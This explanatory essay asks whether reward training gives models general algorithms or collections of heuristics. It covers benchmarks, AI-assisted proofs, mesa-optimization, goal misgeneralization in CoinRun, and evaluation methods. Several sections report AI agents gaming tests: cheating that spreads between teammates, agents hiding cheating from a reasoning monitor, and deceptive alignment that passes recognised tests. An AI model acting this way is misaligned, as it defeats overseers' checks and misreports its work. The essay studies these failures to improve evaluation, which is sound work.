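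Practice on the public games cannot explain much of a 99.9% score on hidden games with different mechanics, but practice on thousands of similar games might. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. A developer can have a model repeatedly invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta. This is the benchmark's colour code, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

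Specialized preparation can also raise scores on the games considerably. Faisal reports that the winning system in the 2026 competition, where entries had to run offline, scored 72.56%. Anthropic has not explained why its commercial model Claude Opus 5 jumped to 30%, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes.

If Astra did practise on lookalikes, learning rules for particular games would help it little, given how the designers chose the games. Habits such as testing each key, tracking what changes and revising a failed prediction would help in all of them, and a model with those habits has a general procedure for this family of games. Between these two, the model could have learned a large stock of familiar mechanics, such as patrols and extending arms, and become good at recognizing which ones a new game uses. That would work well until a game used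 a mechanic unlike any in the stock. The designers' test for similarity doesn't rule out this kind of learning, since two games can share a mechanic and still need quite different programs.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. All the games are deterministic and have a fixed goal, so a rule that holds once will hold again, and the player can test one guess at a time. Success outside this format would be stronger evidence. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff, though it is the sequel to a widely written-about game.

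The result also cannot be credited to outcome reward alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Isolating the effect of reward would require comparing the same model's scores before and after reinforcement learning, in the same harness.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot have read the answer to an open mathematical problem, because nobody knows it, whereas the designers of a game know how to win it.

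In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal reports that ARC Prize groups this proof with OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. ARC Prize thinks both proofs show the abilities its games test, which are finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

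So Claude can contribute to a correct argument that did not exist before. Proof is also a far stricter test than the usual outcome reward. A model asked for a rule about trains could pass the test by listing the trains' names, but a formal proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. Even a valid proof does not show how the model found the steps.

A general algorithm can find a proof of any provable statement by writing out every possible text in order of length and checking each one, but this would take far too long. If a proof had 1,000 lines, with only two plausible choices for each, there would be about 10^301 candidates. However much computing power a search has, it must rule out nearly all of them by judging what is worth trying.

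Countdown had the same structure on a small scale. Answers could be checked reliably, but judgements about which expressions were promising could be wrong. Such judgement is a heuristic, so solving an open problem is good evidence that a model's heuristics work well beyond the problems it trained on, but much weaker evidence that it has an algorithm in the strict sense.

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together, so some of the judgement was probably human. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for over 160 years, and if Alpöge chose the approach, that choice may have been the hardest part of the work or only a small part of it. Running the same model without Alpöge, or with a less expert partner, would help separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's.

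### One success and many attempts

Models have produced several proofs, which are harder to attribute to a lucky match between a problem and a model's strengths than a single proof would be. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about covering the links of a network with loops. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said that this model had also helped solve long-standing problems.

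A list of successes could easily result from massive search, because a problem counts as solved after one success, however many attempts failed. Such a list is in effect a pass@k score with an unknown k, pooled over several models and their human partners. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, gives a model little credit for a level it solves only after many wasted moves.

A model can solve an open mathematical problem and still do poorly at unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture but scored only 7.8% on ARC's hidden games. Even with its reasoning retained, it scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

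It is harder to say whether the new proofs contain new ideas. They may combine known methods in ways nobody had tried, which would still be compositional generalization, on a far larger scale than new patterns in Countdown or new pairs of text functions. Mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing methods, so recombination alone doesn't show that a model relies on narrow rules. According to Faisal, ARC Prize thinks frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will use tasks that require new ideas to test for what the foundation calls the invention gap.

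## What the answer changes when predicting behaviour outside training

Tests on unfamiliar games and open conjectures show how a model did on new problems. Someone deploying a model has to predict how it will do, and the prediction depends on whether reward taught it general algorithms or collections of heuristics.

A model that has learned a collection of heuristics should fail on inputs that its rules don't cover or get wrong. Those inputs depend on accidents of the training data, so the failures should look scattered, and finding one is little help in finding others. A model that has learned a general algorithm should stay competent in new settings, but it should also keep any error in the goal it learned. Its failures should share a cause, and they may be hard to spot because the model does the wrong task well.

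### A coding agent in an unfamiliar codebase

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on open-source projects and rewards it whenever a project's tests pass. An insurer then uses the agent on an old billing system that has few tests and stores money as whole cents.

If the agent has a bag of heuristics, one of its rules might be to add a check wherever a missing value causes a crash, which works in the billing system too. Another might be to multiply amounts by 100 before sending them to a payment service. That was right in every training project, but here it charges customers 100 times too much. An engineer who fixes this error learns nothing about the agent's other faulty rules. If there are 40 of them and each affects one task in 1,000, a trial of 300 random tasks will reveal only about 10 of them.

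An agent with a general procedure would read the code, reproduce the fault, guess its cause and test the guess, finding out about the cents along the way. But in training, passing the tests and writing a correct program nearly always went together, so the reward couldn't distinguish an agent that aims to pass tests from one that aims to write correct programs. Suppose this agent aims to pass tests, and one of the insurer's tests contains a wrong figure. The agent may change the billing formula to match the figure, then find and adjust everything that depends on the formula, so that every test passes. An engineer who understands one such incident, though, knows to look for others wherever the tests differ from what the insurer wants.

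### Learned optimization

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the worry about wrong aims in detail. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks don't search either, but training could produce one that does. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimization, or learned optimization.

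Programmers choose the reward but not the objective of the learned search. Training only favours objectives that lead to good results on the training problems. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent still goes to a door, while the second navigates competently to a red object.

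To show when training would favour search over heuristics, the paper offers a toy model. Training has a total of P bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. There are N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different response. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x), and training spreads the rest over the N situations as ready-made responses. Each situation then gets

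(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and search raises the total only slightly, from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 200 situations, the best x is 100, so all of the training goes into building the search, and the total rises from 50 to 100.

In this model, more varied training should favour search. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and one of them strongly biases it towards search. The model assumes that no ready-made response is useful in more than one situation, but most of the heuristics that researchers have found in networks each apply to many problems.

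Two of the paper's other conjectures fit later results. The first is that memory should favour learned search. The Sokoban network, which has a memory and uses extra time to improve its plans, is one of the clearest cases of learned planning. The second is that penalising running time should favour precomputed rules. In the symbol-rewriting task, a tight limit on length led the model to build up a stock of shortcuts.

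### The coin at the end of the level

In 2019 the worry that an agent could keep its skill outside training but pursue the wrong target was mostly theoretical. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin past enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

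The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. They formally define an agent's goal as misgeneralized if the agent gets low reward outside training, but its moves there are more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a device following fixed responses. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck. The calculation is intractable for large networks.

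Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

A success rate alone can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek its goal. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin was moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin is often on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it without looking for it.

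These experiments do not show learned optimization, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. The agent could be using a handful of heuristics to go right and jump over whatever is in the way. Some details are even evidence against a single internal goal, because the agent's two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, where the coin used to be. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

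Another agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It had trained with few keys and many chests. When keys were plentiful, it took detours to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. An agent planning how to open chests would not do that, but one that simply moved towards keys would.

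So an agent can keep pursuing a wrong target in new levels without having a general planner. It needs only enough skill to get around in those levels and a target that training never distinguished from the right one.

### Many tendencies instead of one aim

The attraction to keys is close to what shard theory would predict. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre CHAI, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope see human values as influences on decisions that are active only in certain contexts, and they think reward strengthens whichever thoughts led up to it. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells their example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, then to keep track of where it might be. Each habit becomes active when the baby might get juice.

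LessWrong's *Shard Theory* applies the idea to networks trained by reinforcement learning. A circuit that leads to reward becomes more likely to activate again in similar circumstances. The coding agent would then have a strong tendency to make the tests pass when the work resembles a training exercise, and perhaps a weak one when an engineer asks for design advice. It would have no single aim to carry over to new settings, and its behaviour would depend on which tendencies each setting activates.

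The blog post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* argues that networks generalize by combining heuristics in new ways. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network has learned from its training data. This is a broader use of the word than in the addition example, where a range rule could not combine with others to handle longer numbers. The post holds that any planning networks do also consists of heuristics. It quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected the heuristics of more powerful systems to become more general without separating into an objective, a model of the world and a search.

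Shah's version is the hardest to dismiss because it is compatible with great competence. It rules out only a single component, the objective, that could be wrong everywhere at once. The split between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic supports this version, as does the chess network that finds a winning sacrifice and then plays a safer move.

The post concedes that almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if the bag can be arbitrarily large, which makes the claim hard to refute. In the comments, one reader proposes limits that would make it testable, such as allowing each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others. Another points to a test with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which turns "stay" into "fgnl", is by far the most common on the internet, while a shift of 1 is the simplest.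 A model using memorized rules should do best at 13, and one using a step-by-step procedure should do best at 1. GPT-4 did well at both, which suggests that it used a mix of the two.

The post's author replies that the model may have a rule for moving each letter one place and a limited ability to chain such rules. But repeatedly applying a one-step rule is a general algorithm in the sense used for carrying, so this disagreement is mostly about terminology.

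The other side can accept that a network is made entirely of simple parts, because its best argument concerns what the parts do together. A system that solves unfamiliar games must fit its steps to outcomes it has never seen, since training could not have stored a response for each one. If it does this reliably across many settings, people can predict its behaviour better from the outcome it brings about than from a list of its rules. The post itself grants that heuristics at the bottom are compatible with any behaviour at the top. Prediction therefore depends on whether the same aim turns up in different contexts, which experiments can test.

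### Does cheating carry over?

Cheating is a good test case. A model that has learned a narrow trick should cheat only where the trick works, while one that has learned to pass by any available means should cheat on other tasks too.

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, as when models list trains instead of finding a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which reward hacking learned in training spread to unrelated tasks. One is Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), which traces broader misalignment to models that learned to exploit their graders. A rule tied to one grader's flaw seems unlikely to have that effect. A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents does not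 prevent it.

Vaid's own 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, concern cheating that an agent picks up from others while it works, with no change to its weights. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

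Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent who cheated wrote original code rather than simply copying. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats agents could see, 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one.

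Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record:

| How the second problem reached the agent | Cheated, after an accepted cheat on the first problem | Cheated, after an empty record on the first problem |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A new agent with the first agent's written notes | 39% | 32% |

With 168 agents in each group, the seven-point difference in the second row could be due to chance. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

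An approach to faulty tests therefore carried over, but only until the conversation ended. This looks more like a tendency triggered by context than a fixed aim. The weights must already have contained the ability to cheat, and a line in a file was enough to bring it out. However, the second problem was of the same type as the first, so these results don't show whether the cheating would extend to a different kind of work.

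Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have badly mispredicted its behaviour in a team.

### Inconsistent and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

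error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Two models might each choose the right option, A, 40% of the time. The first chooses B the other 60% of the time, while the second splits that 60% equally among B, C and D. Both have a total squared error of 1.2. Variance contributes 0.48 to the first model's error and 0.72 to the second's, so their error-incoherence is 40% and 60% respectively.

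The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and safety questions. On questions where models reasoned for longer, variance made up more of the error. Harder questions could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones but much less consistent with one another. (Some questions may simply have more answers that a long argument can make plausible, so the length of the reasoning need not be the cause.)

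Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps.

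Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent. The critique also notes that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. A reply from the paper's side agrees that "coherence" was a confusing term and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

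The measure also doesn't separate heuristics from algorithms. If a heuristic fails on a particular input, the model may give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias, even though its failures look scattered across inputs. A model that follows a sound algorithm but occasionally slips gives different wrong answers, which count as variance. One would expect such slips to produce more variance on longer tasks, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

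These experiments also could not have revealed much about wrong aims, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets. They believe that their training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified. When an objective is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. A model can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward, as happened in CoinRun, where the training levels left the target ambiguous.

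The distinction does have a practical use. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Repeating a task and comparing the results is therefore an easy way to reduce inconsistent errors, but it doesn't reduce systematic ones. It also helps little when an agent's actions can't be undone.

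### Equal scores, different models

When more than one solution would succeed in training, chance can decide which one a model learns. Developers set a random seed, a number that determines things like a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarizes earlier studies of models that differ only in their seed. These models reach nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual predictions and generalize differently outside the training distribution.

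A test score only loosely limits how much two models' behaviour can differ. Two models that each get 95% of a test right can disagree on up to 10% of it. On inputs unlike the test, the score sets no limit. The agent that seeks doors and the agent that seeks red things get identical scores in every maze that contains only red doors.

Differences between seeds seem to be greatest on rare inputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the word predictions of models trained with different seeds at successive points in training. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Predictions for frequent words converged faster and more reliably than those for rare ones. An ordinary test set contains few rare cases, so it can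 miss these differences.

The effects of training can be uneven. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. All three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, but the share of responses missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy also varied, so a test would have caught this difference. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change the study made to the data or training recipe.

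Safety can vary in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of a small Llama model identically except for the seed. In the most extreme case, a copy could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmful responses.

### What evaluators can do

Evaluators can start by varying length and structure separately. They could give the coding agent short and long tasks in both a familiar and an unfamiliar kind of codebase. An agent that fails only on long tasks may be making occasional mistakes, whereas one that fails on short tasks in the unfamiliar codebase probably lacks a procedure that works there. The number of runs grows quickly. Five lengths, five kinds of codebase and 100 tasks for each combination make 2,500 runs, and a third feature with five values makes 12,500. The method can also only reveal a dependence on features that someone thought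 to vary. For example, CoinRun's 100,000 training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was in the same place in all of them.

Checking how a model reached its answer, as well as the answer itself, catches some failures that no score would show. Helff and colleagues' renaming test requires a second check of each answer but no access to the model's internals. Such checks are most valuable on difficult tasks, where most of the shortcuts occurred. For a coding agent, hidden tests with new inputs would expose a program that returns stored answers, and Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after such tests. A change like renaming is harder to design for a whole codebase than for a list of trains, because every correct solution must still work after the change.

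Reading the model's reasoning is easier but, as with Claude's account of its own addition, less reliable. Vaid also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers made the training reward depend partly on a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Even a reliable check of how a model reaches its answer can miss a wrong goal, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may take valid steps towards it.

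Training a model with several random seeds shows which of its behaviours depend on chance. Repeating all of a large model's training is usually too expensive, but developers can repeat the final stage. This may capture much of the variation, since one study summarized in *Identically Trained Language Models* found that changing the fine-tuning seed adds more disagreement than changing the pretraining seed. Small effects take many runs to detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates about 11 seeds per condition for a difference of 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. *Shallow Beliefs* had four or five runs per condition, which is too few for a p-value below 0.008 even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other.

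Training several seeds and keeping the one that tests best works better for some tasks than others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared image classifiers by how often they were mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer after small changes to an image. The correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars. Comparing seeds also can't reveal an error that they all share. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals with every seed they tried, because the training levels favoured those goals.

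Rare cases need tests of their own, because random sampling seldom reaches them. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it, and it takes about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Evaluators can instead create the situation deliberately, for example by moving the coin, putting a wrong figure in a test, or showing an agent that a teammate's cheat was accepted. This takes either a good guess about what training left ambiguous or a search that uses a lot of computation, like the one that found KataGo's blind spot. Tests like these also don't show how often the failure will happen in use.

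Developers can then add the cases they find to training, with varying success. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze where the target was a piece of cheese near one corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Training KataGo on ring attacks did not protect it from slightly different ones.

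All four methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible exception, deceptive alignment, in which a capable system with the wrong objective understands the training objective and follows it only to serve its own. Such a system could pass every behavioural test it recognized as a test. Evaluators would need evidence from inside the network to detect it, but researchers have so far worked out only parts of what large language models compute.
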